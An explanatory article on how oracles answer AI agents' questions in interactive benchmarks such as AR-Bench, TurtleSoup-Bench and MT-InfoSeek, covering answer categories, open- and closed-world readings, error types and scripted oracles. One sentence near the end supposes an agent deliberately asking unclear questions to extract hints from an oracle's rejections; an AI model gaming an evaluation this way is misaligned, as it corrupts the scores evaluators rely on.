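# Yes, No or Unknown: How Reliable Are the Oracles That Answer AI Agents in Interactive Evaluations?

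## How an interactive evaluation works and what the oracle does in it

An interactive evaluation is a test in which an AI agent starts with too little information to solve a task and has to get the rest by asking questions. An ordinary benchmark gives the model everything it needs at the start. Researchers build interactive evaluations from guessing games such as Twenty Questions, riddles, number puzzles, and more practical material such as medical guidelines and web pages. The oracle is the component that answers the agent's questions. *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Interactions* (Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent that knows everything and always answers correctly. In practice, benchmarks use computer programs or language models as oracles, and the language models make mistakes.

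### The loop

An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task. It starts from a hidden truth, which may be a text, a table, a number or the state of a program. The agent cannot see this truth, but it gets a short description of the task and a limit on the number of questions. It asks a question, the oracle checks the hidden truth and replies, usually with yes, no or unknown, and the agent uses the reply to choose its next question. At the end, the agent submits a solution, and a grader compares it with the hidden truth.

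Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, put this loop into notation. Each task $x$ has a hidden truth $y^*(x)$. At round $t$ the agent, written $\pi$, has in front of it the history

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_t),$$

where each $a$ is an earlier action of the agent and each $o$ is a message it received. The first message, $o_1$, is the task description. The agent picks its next action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and receives the reply $o_{t+1}$. Every action has a known cost $c(a_t)$, and the costs together may not exceed a budget $B$. If $\hat{y}$ is the solution that the agent finally submits, its score is

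$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y} = y^*(x)\}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t c(a_t) \le B.$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so its average over many tasks is the probability that the agent gives a correct final answer within the budget.

Benchmarks specify these symbols differently. In the riddles that Yue and colleagues use, the agent has 20 rounds, and each question or attempted solution uses one. After a wrong attempt, the agent may keep asking questions if it has rounds left. In AR-Bench, from Zhou, Feng and colleagues' *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025), the agent may ask 25 questions and must then give a single solution.

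A score of this kind measures questioning only if the agent can't solve the task without asking questions. To check this, Yue and colleagues had six models try to solve their 46 riddles from the opening text alone, and all six scored 0%. Everything else the agent learns about a riddle comes from the oracle's replies. Other tasks can be partly solved without questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on MediQ, a benchmark of medical consultations, a mid-sized model answers roughly 60–70% of cases correctly before asking anything. The oracle matters less there because much of the score doesn't depend on its replies.

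### An example: the dead man's letter

The riddles are situation puzzles, also called turtle soup. The player is given a strange short story and asks yes/no questions to find the hidden explanation. The running example here comes from AR-Bench. A family receives a letter from a man who was declared dead by the authorities and buried months earlier. How is that possible?

The hidden truth is a paragraph long. The man had become involved in crime, and rival groups and the police were closing in on him, so he decided to fake his death. Trusted contacts arranged transport, he gathered supplies, and he staged an accident so convincing that officials declared him dead and a burial followed. He now lives on a remote island, and he wrote to his family from there to tell them that he was safe and that they had to keep his secret.

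An oracle with this text in front of it has an easy time with questions like these:

| Question from the agent | Correct answer | Ground in the hidden truth |
|---|---|---|
| Was the man actually dead when he was declared dead? | No | He had staged the accident |
| Did the man fake his death to escape from something or someone? | Yes | Rivals and police threatened him |
| Did other people help him disappear? | Yes | Trusted contacts arranged transport |
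| Did he want his family to tell others that he was alive? | No | The letter asked for secrecy |
| Was the man left-handed? | Unknown | The text gives no information on this |

The first two questions and their answers come from Zhou and colleagues, and the other three are further examples. These five are easy to classify, but some other questions about the man are harder.

Each reply helps the agent narrow down the possible explanations. At first, many stories fit the letter. The man may have posted it before he died, somebody may have forged it, or he may be a ghost, since AR-Bench deliberately includes some supernatural puzzles. A "no" to the first question rules out every story in which he had died. A "yes" to the second supplies a motive, and the agent can then ask about enemies, debts or the law. After a handful of such replies, the agent could write that the man faked his death to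 escape people who were after him and later wrote from hiding. It still wouldn't know about the island or the helpers, but it has rounds left to find out.

### Oracle, grader and simulated user

Papers use the word "judge" for at least three different jobs. The oracle answers questions during the episode, and the grader scores the final solution. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person an agent is meant to help, answering in free text as a customer or patient would. Any of the three can fail while the others work, so it helps to know which one a paper means.

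The Entity-Deduction Arena is a version of Twenty Questions with common objects and celebrities as the hidden truths. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* (Zhang, Lu and Jaitly, 2024), which introduced it, calls the answering model the judge, but a simple text match decides whether the agent wins. When the agent's message contains the name of the hidden object, the program replaces the model's reply with "Bingo!" and ends the game. In AR-Bench's situation puzzles, the judge is also the model that answers questions. AR-Bench grades the final solution separately, with a character-level F1 score that balances how much of the solution's text matches the hidden truth against how much of the hidden truth the solution covers. The answering model, Llama-3.1-405B, also decides how many of a puzzle's key questions the agent's conversation has settled so far,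 which AR-Bench uses for a separate progress score.

In *What to Ask Next?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide TurtleSoup-Bench into a Questioner, a Responder and a scoring protocol that rates the logic, details and conclusion of the final story. They specify the Responder as a "deterministic and truthful" environment, but only a comparison with independently checked answers can establish whether a particular oracle meets that specification.

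| Benchmark | Name for the oracle | Possible replies | How the final solution gets its grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-Deduction Arena, Zhang and colleagues | judge | yes, no, maybe ("dunno" for celebrities) | text match |
| AR-Bench puzzles, Zhou and colleagues | judge | yes, no, unknown | character-level F1 |
| TurtleSoup-Bench, Zhou and colleagues | Responder | yes, no, unknown, plus a mark on key clues | ratings of logic, details and conclusion |
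| Interactive Benchmarks puzzles, Yue and colleagues | Judge | yes, no, both, irrelevant | verdict of the same Judge |

The last row shows one model in two roles. During an episode, the Judge of Yue and colleagues answers the agent's questions and also rules each attempted solution "correct" or "incorrect". In one episode that they print in full, the Judge ruled the agent's first attempt, in round 17, incorrect. The agent then got the missing detail from two more questions, both answered yes, and the Judge ruled its attempt in round 20 correct. The verdict in round 17 had therefore given the agent information, much as an oracle's reply would. A wrong verdict at that point would have ended the episode too early or sent the agent away from a good solution.

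In the same team's web-design task, the Judge takes on the third role, standing in for a user's wishes. A vision-language model turns a screenshot of the target page into a deliberately incomplete description, which serves as the user's request. In each of 20 rounds, the agent submits a page and asks one question of the form "Compared with the target, should I ...?" The Judge still answers like an oracle, comparing the submitted page with the fixed target and replying only yes or no. It later scores the finished page as well.

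Free text makes faults harder to locate. Huang and colleagues point out that when an agent fails with a simulated user, the cause may be a bad question, an uninformative reply, or a reply that does not correspond to any of the facts the task depends on. Some role-played answerers also mislead on purpose. AR-Bench also contains murder mysteries in which the agent interrogates five suspects, all played by a language model, and one is instructed to sow confusion. A misleading reply from that suspect is part of the task, whereas in the letter puzzle it would be a fault in the test.

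Oracles come in two kinds. A scripted oracle computes its answers by fixed rules or code. In AR-Bench's number game, for example, a function counts how many digits of a four-digit guess are right and how many are in the wrong place. A model-based oracle is a language model that is given the hidden truth and rules for answering. Benchmarks use this kind when the agent may ask any question in ordinary language.

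### Agent and oracle produce the score together

The formula assumes an omniscient oracle. With an actual one, the expected score depends on both the agent and the oracle, although readers of a results table take it as a property of the agent. In the notation above, the agent chooses $a_t$, but the oracle supplies $o_{t+1}$, which stays in the history for every later choice. On the riddles of Yue and colleagues, for instance, Gemini-3-flash scored 30.4% and GPT-5-mini 17.4%, with a third model, Grok-4.1-fast, answering every question and ruling on every solution. Yue and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, since absolute scores shift when another model takes over as Judge.

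Even a small error rate per answer can affect a large share of episodes. Zhang and colleagues had volunteers check 300 replies for each of their two sets of hidden truths and found that their oracle, GPT-3.5-turbo, was wrong about 3% of the time. If errors are independent, a game of 20 questions has a $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or about 46%, chance of containing at least one. That oracle is now outdated, and newer ones do better. Huang and colleagues audited GPT-5-mini as the oracle in Twenty Questions and found no identifiable error in 110 of 111 episodes. However, their audit covered only questions to which two reference models had both given the same definite yes or no, so it left out most of the questions that an oracle is most likely to get wrong.

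Zhang and colleagues defend their noisy oracle by arguing that the noise is the same for every agent. But agents ask the same oracle different questions, and one that asks subtle questions may get more wrong answers than one that asks plain questions. In the results table, this would look like a difference in skill. Small puzzle sets make the problem worse. In a set of 46 riddles, a single wrong reply that turns a success into a failure lowers the final score by 2.2 percentage points.

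### The confusion matrix and the two main errors

To describe how an oracle errs, one needs a set of questions with known correct answers. The confusion matrix is a table that sets those correct answers against the replies the oracle gave. The numbers below are invented, for an oracle that has answered 100 questions:

| Correct answer | Oracle replies yes | Oracle replies no | Oracle replies unknown | Total |
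|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 36 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| **No** | 2 | 33 | 5 | 40 |
| **Unknown** | 1 | 3 | 16 | 20 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the correct replies (36, 33 and 16), for an accuracy of 85%. The other 15 replies are errors of three kinds. In eight cases, the oracle replied "unknown" although the hidden truth settled the question, an error called a false unknown. In three, it gave a flipped answer, replying "yes" when the truth was no or "no" when the truth was yes. In the remaining four, it replied "yes" or "no" to a question that the hidden truth leaves open.

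The accuracy figure doesn't show this division. Another oracle could also score 85% with 15 flipped answers and no false unknowns, and it would be much less useful in the letter puzzle. Suppose the agent asks whether the man faked his death to escape from something or someone. A false unknown uses up a round and may lead the agent to conclude wrongly that the motive is unimportant, but the true story remains possible. If the oracle instead flips the answer to "no" and the agent believes it, the agent rules out the true story and has to look for another reason to fake a death. Later correct replies will then fit its explanation less and less well.

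Real oracles appear to disagree mostly about when to answer "unknown". When Huang and colleagues put the same 545 Twenty Questions queries to three oracle models, most disagreements were between a definite answer and "pass", the study's equivalent of "unknown", and few were between "yes" and "no". The models did sometimes give opposite answers, even to simple questions. When asked whether a T-Rex is a living thing, two models said "no", while the third and a human annotator said "yes".

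## What yes, no and unknown mean, and where they are hard to tell apart

A confusion matrix needs one correct category for every question. Some questions, such as "Did the man fake his death?", have one, but on many others two careful people who have read the same hidden truth can reasonably disagree. Some of this disagreement comes from how agents word their questions, and the rest comes from the categories, which benchmarks define differently.

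### The answering rules in TurtleSoup-Bench

In TurtleSoup-Bench, the oracle gets the short story that the agent sees, the hidden truth and a page of rules. Zhou and colleagues instruct it to rely on these two texts alone and to treat each question as a guess about the story. The rules come down to this:

- Yes: the guess agrees with the texts, or follows from them by "direct and necessary logical inference".
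- No: the guess contradicts the texts, or the same kind of inference shows that it is false.
- Unknown: the texts do not mention the matter and no such inference settles it, or an answer would require outside common sense or extra assumptions.

In logical terms, let $T$ stand for the two texts together and $q$ for the statement inside the question, so that "Did the man fake his death?" becomes "The man faked his death." A text entails a statement, $T \models q$, if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. With $\neg q$ for the negation of $q$, the rules are:

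$$
\text{reply}(q) =
\begin{cases}
\text{yes} & \text{if } T \models q \\
\text{no} & \text{if } T \models \neg q \\
\text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

If $T$ does not contradict itself, every clear statement falls under exactly one of the three cases. Negating the question swaps "yes" and "no" and leaves "unknown" unchanged.

Strict entailment is rare in ordinary language, however. Zhou and colleagues illustrate "no" with a solution in which the killer wore a red coat and an agent that asks whether the killer wore a blue one. The answer "no" follows only if the killer wore a single coat of a single colour, which is not in the text. Readers supply such knowledge without noticing. An oracle that applied the ban on common sense literally would have to answer "unknown" to this question and many others.

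Benchmarks differ in how much inference they allow. The oracle prompt in Zhou and colleagues' AR-Bench permits "reasonable inference", a looser standard than the necessary inference that TurtleSoup-Bench requires. One of the questions about the dead man's letter is whether his criminal activities put his family in danger. AR-Bench gives the correct answer as "yes", but the hidden truth mentions only threats to the man's own life. It is reasonable to guess that violent rivals might also threaten his family, but this doesn't necessarily follow, so the correct reply under TurtleSoup-Bench's rules would be "unknown". An agent told "yes" may conclude that he disappeared to protect his family, a motive that isn't in the hidden truth.

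### Open-world and closed-world readings

TurtleSoup-Bench's rules follow an open-world reading, in which the text describes part of a world and whatever it leaves out could be true or false. Under a closed-world reading, the text is complete and everything it does not entail is false, so the oracle answers "yes" if $T \models q$ and "no" otherwise. Airline staff read a passenger list this way when they conclude that anyone not listed is not on the flight.

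The choice of reading makes no difference to questions that the text settles, but it changes the category of all the others:

| Question about the dead man's letter | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| Did the man fake his death? | Yes | Yes |
| Did he move to a big city? | No | No |
| Was the coffin empty? | Unknown | No |
| Was there anything in the coffin? | Unknown | No |
| Was the man left-handed? | Unknown | No |

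The two coffin questions show a weakness of the closed-world reading. The hidden truth mentions a burial but not what was in the coffin, so both questions get a "no", although the coffin must have been either empty or not. An agent that asked both would get contradictory answers even though the oracle had followed its rule exactly.

Human storytellers mix the two readings. Suppose the hidden truth doesn't mention any siblings. If a player asks whether the man had a twin brother, most storytellers would answer "no", because a twin would have been an important part of the explanation. If the player asks whether he had a sister, the same storytellers would probably answer "unknown" or "it doesn't matter". They treat the hidden truth as complete for facts that would have changed the plot and as incomplete for everything else. Players usually understand this, but the correct answer then depends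 on a judgement about what would have mattered.

Model-based oracles sometimes answer in the same way. In the episode where the Judge of Yue and colleagues rejected an attempt in round 17, the narrator kills his eldest brother soon after his second brother has died of an illness. The hidden explanation is that the narrator had always slept between the two and could not get used to the empty side of the bed. Early on, the agent asked whether the eldest brother had started rolling onto the narrator in his sleep, and the Judge answered "no". The hidden truth does not include how the eldest brother slept, so the "no" has no support as a statement about him. But if it means "that is not why he was killed", it is correct and helpful, because the hidden truth gives the full motive.

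### The two senses of "unknown"

"Unknown" can mean that the hidden truth contains no answer, or that the answer has no bearing on the solution. These are separate matters. A fact can be true, false or left open, and in each case it may or may not help to solve the puzzle, which gives six combinations:

| | Bears on the solution | Has little bearing on it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Did he fake his death? | Did he gather supplies? |
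| **False** | Did he die before the burial? | Did he leave without supplies? |
| **Left open** | Was the coffin empty? | Was he left-handed? |

Three replies cannot distinguish six combinations. Zhou and colleagues describe the game as people play it with four replies, including separate ones for "unknown" and "irrelevant". For TurtleSoup-Bench, they deliberately merge these two into "unknown" because, they say, neither kind of information advances the solution.

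Their oracle prompt, however, contains no rule about relevance. The question about supplies gets a "yes" under the prompt because the text mentions them, but "unknown" would also be acceptable under the paper's definition because the supplies hardly matter. Anyone who checks this oracle's answers has to choose between the prompt and the definition, since an "unknown" that is correct under the definition can be a false unknown under the prompt.

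TurtleSoup-Bench does give the agent some information about relevance. The model judges, in a separate prompt, whether a question touches one of the key clues that experts wrote down for the puzzle, and if it does, the program adds a mark to the reply. With three replies, each marked or unmarked, the agent can receive six different messages. In one episode that Zhou and colleagues print in full, the narrator ignores a lover's apology and later regrets it. The agent asked whether finding an item the lover left behind triggered the regret, and it received "unknown" with the key-clue mark. This message contradicts itself if "unknown" means that the information doesn't advance the solution, and makes sense only if "unknown" means that the text gives no answer.

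Knowing what is relevant helps the agent a great deal. In a test with DeepSeek-R1 on the benchmark's expert-written puzzles, removing the key-clue mark lowered the overall score from 57.1 to 46.7 out of 100. This was the largest effect of any single component the team removed, although they ran each puzzle only once.

Without the mark, an agent that receives "unknown" can't tell whether to drop the topic or ask about another part of it. TurtleSoup-Bench's instructions tell the agent to change direction after two consecutive unknowns. This works well if the topic is irrelevant, but it leads the agent away from the solution if the agent has found the right topic and is asking for details that the text omits.

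### What other sets of replies reveal and hide

SPLAT, a collection of 975 situation puzzles from Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Weak-eval-Strong* (2024), uses the answers "yes", "no" and "irrelevant". Interactive Benchmarks adds "both". Yue and colleagues use "both" for a compound or underspecified question whose parts have different truth values, and "irrelevant" for a question that does not bear on the puzzle's causal chain.

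| Reply | Benchmark | What the agent learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | AR-Bench | The text gives no answer | Whether the topic matters |
| unknown | TurtleSoup-Bench | The text gives no answer, or the answer is unimportant | Which of the two applies |
| irrelevant | SPLAT, Interactive Benchmarks | The solution lies elsewhere | Whether the statement is true, false or open |
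| both | Interactive Benchmarks | The question mixes true and false parts | Which part is true |

In SPLAT and Interactive Benchmarks, the oracle has no suitable reply to an important question that the hidden truth doesn't settle. It has to call the question irrelevant or give an unsupported "yes" or "no", such as the "no" about the sleeping brother. In AR-Bench and TurtleSoup-Bench, the oracle can say that the text gives no answer, but it can't tell the agent that a true fact is a distraction.

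### Hard questions about the dead man's letter

The differences are easiest to see with questions an agent might ask about the letter. The replies in this table are worked out from the definitions, not taken from actual runs.

| Question | Yes, no, unknown | Yes, no, irrelevant | Yes, no, both, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an accident? | No | No | Both |
| Was the coffin empty? | Unknown | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
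| Did he fake his death and move to a big city? | No | No | Both |
| Did his killer know him? | No or unknown | No or irrelevant | No or irrelevant |
| Did he do something to his family? | Yes | Yes | Both |

The man staged his accident, so the strict answer is "no". But the staging is central to the solution, and an agent that receives "no" may stop considering accidents altogether. "Yes" suggests that he had a real accident, but an oracle could easily give that answer because the word "accident" appears in the hidden truth. "Both" fits best because it signals that something is odd about the accident and that the agent should ask again.

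The coffin question is clear, but the text doesn't answer it. "Unknown" is correct and does little harm. In the other two sets of replies, "irrelevant" is the only one that doesn't invent a fact, but it is misleading because the burial of a living man is what needs explaining. An agent that trusts this reply might stop asking about the burial.

The question about the big city is compound, and a statement of the form "A and B" is false if either part is false. He went to a remote island, so "no" is correct, but the agent can't tell which part was wrong and may discard the faked death, which it had guessed correctly. Zhou and colleagues forbid their agent to ask compound questions, but their rules for the oracle don't cover cases where it asks one anyway.

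"Did his killer know him?" presupposes that somebody killed him. If nobody did, the oracle could answer "no", because it is false that he had a killer who knew him, or it could treat the question as having no answer, because there is no killer. Either way, the reply is likely to mislead. After "no", the agent will probably look for a stranger who killed him, and after "unknown", it will still believe there was a killer. "Irrelevant" at least discourages further questions about the killer. None of the answer sets allows the oracle to reply that there was no killer.

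The last question is too vague. The man wrote to his family, which is doing something, so the literal answer is "yes". The agent probably wants to know whether he harmed them, in which case the answer should be "no", or "unknown" under the strictest rules. An oracle that guesses what the agent means will sometimes guess wrong, while one that answers the literal question will give true answers that the agent misunderstands.

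### Why TurtleBench merged "incorrect" and "unknown"

Human annotators run into the same difficulties. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) collected guesses for *TurtleBench* from real players of an online turtle-soup game. In two weeks, more than 4,000 people made over 26,000 guesses about 32 stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ruled each guess correct, incorrect or unknown. Many players complained that its rulings were unreasonable, so the team built a dataset with human labels.

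They first removed duplicates, questions that don't fit the categories (such as how old a man is) and guesses that were too vague, such as one that a man did "something" to his wife's best friend. Then they labelled 4,448 guesses with the same three categories. The annotators often found it hard to choose between "incorrect" and "unknown". For example, Yu and colleagues considered both labels reasonable for the guess "The turtle is kept by a man". If a story doesn't say where its turtle came from, an annotator using an open-world reading can answer "unknown" because the story leaves the matter open, while one using a closed-world reading can answer "incorrect" because the story contains no such man.

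The team counted every "unknown" as "incorrect" to keep the labels stable, so the final dataset of 1,532 guesses has two labels. Annotators only have to decide whether the text supports a guess, and no longer have to distinguish guesses it rules out from guesses it merely fails to support.

That boundary can be unclear too. When the AR-Bench team used TurtleBench to test possible oracles, they found many of its questions ambiguous. In one story, a hot-air balloon runs out of fuel over a desert, and the guess "The hot air balloon malfunctioned" is labeled "correct". Zhou and colleagues point out that running out of fuel does not directly imply a malfunction. The label could therefore arguably be "incorrect".

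The merger suits TurtleBench because its guesses are fixed in advance. A model labels each one, the program compares the label with the human one, and nobody has to act on the result. In an interactive evaluation, the agent would receive the merged label as an answer and reason from it. Suppose it asks whether the coffin was empty, and the oracle answers "no" because the text doesn't say. The agent may conclude that there was a body in the coffin and spend several rounds asking whose it was. Answering "not confirmed" instead would avoid this mistake without making the answers less stable, but the agent would then never learn for certain that a guess is false.

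### The same boundary in textual entailment

The problem also exists outside puzzles. In textual entailment, also called natural language inference, the task is to decide how a statement relates to a text. The three usual labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral, which correspond to yes, no and unknown. Suppose the text is "A woman is reading on a train" and the statement is "A woman is reading in a café". The two contradict each other if they describe the same woman at the same moment, but the statement is neutral if they may describe different women. Two people can read both sentences correctly and still choose different labels, because the instructions don't say which to assume.

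In a situation puzzle, the agent and the oracle are at least talking about the same events, but they may make different assumptions about whether the hidden truth is complete. The effect is similar, because whether the answer should be "no" or "unknown" depends on that assumption, which can't be settled from the text.

In a study of SPLAT, Chen and colleagues chose 60 puzzles and had three people per puzzle answer a model's questions with yes, no or irrelevant. People agreed on about 93% of answers for easy puzzles, 94% for medium ones and 93% for hard ones. These figures pool all three replies, so they don't show which replies people found hard to tell apart. But if an oracle disagrees with a single annotator on a similar 6–7% of answers, some of its apparent errors may be answers that a second annotator would also have given.

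### Better puzzles and better replies

One remedy is to leave out puzzles whose hidden truth gives too little detail. In one SPLAT puzzle, a driver without working headlights avoids a black cat on a road with a broken streetlamp. The hidden truth says only that it was daylight, which solves the riddle but leaves almost every question about the driver, the car or the road unanswered. SPLAT's hidden truths average about 46 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 143 in TurtleSoup-Bench.

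Most quality checks concern the solution. For AR-Bench's puzzles, Zhou and colleagues checked that each hidden truth explains the strange story and does not contradict itself. A text can pass this test and still leave many questions open, as the dead man's letter does. For Interactive Benchmarks, Yue and colleagues kept a puzzle only if its explanation was detailed enough for the oracle to settle intermediate questions as well as final solutions. The puzzle about the brothers passed this filter, yet the agent asked a question that its text does not answer. No text of reasonable length can answer everything an agent might ask, but authors can run a few trial episodes and add sentences to the hidden truth that settle the disputed questions, such as one about the coffin that would settle both coffin questions.

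Removing bad questions works only for a fixed dataset such as TurtleBench. In a live episode, the oracle has to reply to whatever the agent asks. Answering "both" helps with some compound questions, but not with one that combines a true part and an unknown part, such as "Did he fake his death and bury an empty coffin?" A request to rephrase would cover more cases, including vague wording and false presuppositions. AR-Bench already has a fixed reply for messages that aren't proper questions, such as requests for the solution. Extending it to unclear questions would be a small change, but the benchmark would then need a rule on whether such a reply uses up a round. If it doesn't, an agent could ask unclear questions on purpose and learn something from which ones the oracle rejects.

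The remaining remedy is to give absent and irrelevant facts separate labels, as people do when they play the game. The coffin question would get "the story doesn't specify", and a question about the man's supplies could get "yes, but it isn't important". Such replies make the task easier, since every hint about relevance narrows the search. Whatever the replies mean, a choice among four can carry up to 2 bits of information, compared with about 1.6 bits for a choice among three. Yue and colleagues restrict the Judge to four short replies to avoid giving away too much. Scores on the same puzzles are therefore not comparable when the sets of replies differ. Each new label also adds a distinction on which annotators and oracles can disagree, and relevance is especially hard to judge when a question concerns a minor detail of an important event.

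## Scripted oracles: answers computed by rules or code

A scripted oracle avoids most disputes over categories because its designers decide in advance what the agent may ask and how to compute each answer. The answers are exact if the code is right. They also let researchers check things that are hard to establish in free conversation, such as whether the agent had gathered enough information before it answered.

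### One guess in Guessing Numbers

The simplest case is Guessing Numbers, the number game in AR-Bench. The hidden truth is a number with four different digits, such as 5281. Zero may come first, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. The agent can ask only by proposing a number. For a guess $p$ and a hidden number $g$, the function of Zhou and colleagues returns the number of digits in the right place, $r$, and in the wrong place, $m$:

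$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}\{p_i = g_i\}, \qquad m = \left|\{p_1,\dots,p_4\} \cap \{g_1,\dots,g_4\}\right| - r.$$

Suppose the agent guesses 1234:

| Position | Guess | Hidden number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 belongs in position 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | right place |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 does not occur |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 does not occur |

The reply is one digit in the right place and one in the wrong place. Any of the four guessed digits could be the one in the right place, any of the other three could be the misplaced one, and the misplaced digit could go in either of two positions. The six digits not in the guess can fill the last two positions in 6 × 5 = 30 ways, so 4 × 3 × 2 × 30 = 720 numbers fit the reply. This single reply has ruled out six sevenths of the possibilities. If a bug had made the function report two misplaced digits and none in the right place, 1,260 numbers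 would remain, and 5281 would not be among them.

Because the feedback is exact, any mistake in using it is the agent's own. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, misunderstood the feedback in 61% of the games it failed. In AR-Bench's situation puzzles, the oracle is a model that is about 96% accurate, so they would have to rule out a misleading answer before attributing a mistake to the agent.

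### Hidden functions and executable games

Other benchmarks apply the same principle to more complicated hidden truths. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark called Oracle. It contains 96 "black boxes", each a hidden function $f$. The agent submits an input $x$ and receives $f(x)$, usually for 10 or 20 turns. The function may be a cipher that turns letters into numbers, an electronic circuit, or a moving ball whose position the agent can request at any time.

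After exploring, the agent must predict the function's output for inputs it has not tried, so remembering earlier replies is not enough. The grader only has to compare the prediction with $f(x)$. The agent never has to put the rule into words, so the grader does not have to decide whether the agent's wording matches a hidden answer, as it would in a situation puzzle. OpenAI's o3, the best of 19 models in 2025, scored over 70% on most groups of easy black boxes and about 40% on most groups of hard ones.

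*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents 474 executable games built around hidden sets, sequences, trees and graphs. In a minimal example, the program picks a number from 1 to 4, and the agent may ask whether it is odd, greater than a given number, or equal to a particular number. The agent must put each query in a fixed format, which the program reads by exact pattern matching.

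Each game also includes a function that lists every legal query, so a researcher can collect all the evidence an agent could have obtained. No such list exists for a conversation. The program can also be set to give a wrong answer. In one experiment, it answered the agent's second query falsely and corrected the answer on the next turn. Gemini-3.1-pro's success rate fell from 74.2% to 57.6%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 49.2% to 36.7%. Because the code produced the error, Fan and colleagues knew exactly when it occurred and when the agent received the correction.

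### Knowing what the agent needed to ask

None of these designs identifies the questions that the agent should have asked. MT-InfoSeek, the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, does so for most of its tasks by writing them as constraint satisfaction problems. Such a problem has variables, rules that connect them, a few known values and a target whose value the agent must find. Huang and colleagues give an example from school arithmetic, shortened here:

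$$T = 3C, \qquad F_3 = T - F_1 - F_2, \qquad F_2 = 25.$$

The target is $F_3$. Substituting the known values gives $F_3 = 3C - F_1 - 25$, so the agent needs both $C$ and $F_1$. If it asks for $C$ and learns that $C = 20$, it knows only that $F_1 + F_3 = 35$. The variables $C$ and $F_1$ form a minimal sufficient set, meaning a smallest set of variables whose values always determine the target. The size of this set, here 2, measures how much information is missing.

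The benchmark can therefore score the questions separately from the answer. Its main measure, final sufficiency, records whether the replies the agent collected allow only one value for the target. An agent that guesses $F_3$ correctly after one query gets credit for accuracy but not for sufficiency, while an agent that collects both values and then subtracts wrongly gets credit only for sufficiency. On the logic problems, models answered correctly when they were given the values they needed, so their failures came from asking too few questions or the wrong ones.

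An oracle can sometimes choose between several correct answers. In the logic problems, the target has a fixed value, but several combinations of the other variables may be compatible with it. Huang and colleagues wrote three oracles that choose among these combinations differently. A cooperative one picks the values that help the agent most, an adversarial one picks values that keep the target uncertain for as long as possible, and a third picks at random. Models did best with the cooperative oracle. Scores can therefore differ even between oracles that make no mistakes, so a benchmark's documentation has to state which policy its oracle uses.

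### Translating a free question into a program

In a hybrid design, the agent asks a question in ordinary language, a language model translates it into a short program, and a computer runs the program on the hidden truth to get the answer. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* with a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. One player, the Captain, has to find four ships on an eight-by-eight grid. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board and answers questions with yes or no.

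If the Captain asks "Does E7 have a part of a ship?", the model acting as Spotter writes a function that converts E7 into row 5 and column 7, reads that square and returns true if it holds anything other than water. The model has to understand the question, but the code finds and reads the square. Questions about a ship's length or direction work the same way, with a few more lines of code.

To measure accuracy, Grand and colleagues had 42 people play 126 games. Experts then labelled the players' questions with the correct answers, and the team kept the 931 on which all annotators agreed. The human Spotters had answered 92.5% of these correctly. The study put the same questions to 15 models, with and without code:

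| Spotter | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% | 82.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 62.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| o3 | 92.8% | 91.4% |

Across all 15 models, reasoning and code together added 14.7 percentage points on average. Most of the benefit went to weaker models, which often misread the grid. GPT-5 gained little and o3 lost slightly, partly because about 2% of o3's replies in this condition had an invalid format. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and a newer one would probably gain even less from code on a grid this small.

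Most of the remaining errors involve language. With code, GPT-5 answered 98.0% of the simple questions correctly, compared with 92.8% for the human players. On questions that were vague, ambiguous or dependent on earlier moves and messages, it got 88.2% right, while people got 91.9%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team had removed questions that were unanswerable or that the experts disagreed on.

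### How exact code gives wrong answers

**Misread questions.** A program can run without an error message and return a definite answer to the wrong question. Grand and colleagues print two examples. One player asked whether any part of an undiscovered boat was in "Row e", but the program checks column 5. Another player asked whether any horizontal ships were left and then followed up with "is it in either row c or e?" The program for the follow-up checks only whether any horizontal ship is left and does not check rows C and E.

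The same thing happens when a model matches a question to an entry on a list. In MT-InfoSeek's medical tasks, the agent asks free-form questions, and a language model decides which item of a clinical guideline each one matches. Huang and colleagues checked 200 of these decisions by hand and found that 7% were clear mismatches and 5% were borderline. In one case, the agent asked what type of hair loss a patient had, and the oracle matched this to a question about whether the hair loss had lasted less than a year. The value it returned may have been correct for the duration, but the agent learned nothing about the type.

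**Missing and conflicting entries.** Grand and colleagues also tested their methods on *Guess Who?*, in which the agent has to identify one of 100 characters from their features. GPT-5 answered the questions in that experiment, but a simple program using the same character table could go wrong. For example, the entry for a character called Elena has no field for handedness. If the agent asks whether she is left-handed, an ordinary comparison between the missing value and "left" returns false. A program that doesn't check for missing values would then answer "no", applying the closed-world reading by accident.

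Elena's entry also contradicts itself. Her list of accessories contains only a scarf, but her eyewear style is "round". A program that looks for glasses among the accessories would answer "no", while one that checks the eyewear style would answer "yes". The team had made sure that all the characters could be told apart, but that check doesn't detect contradictions within a single entry.

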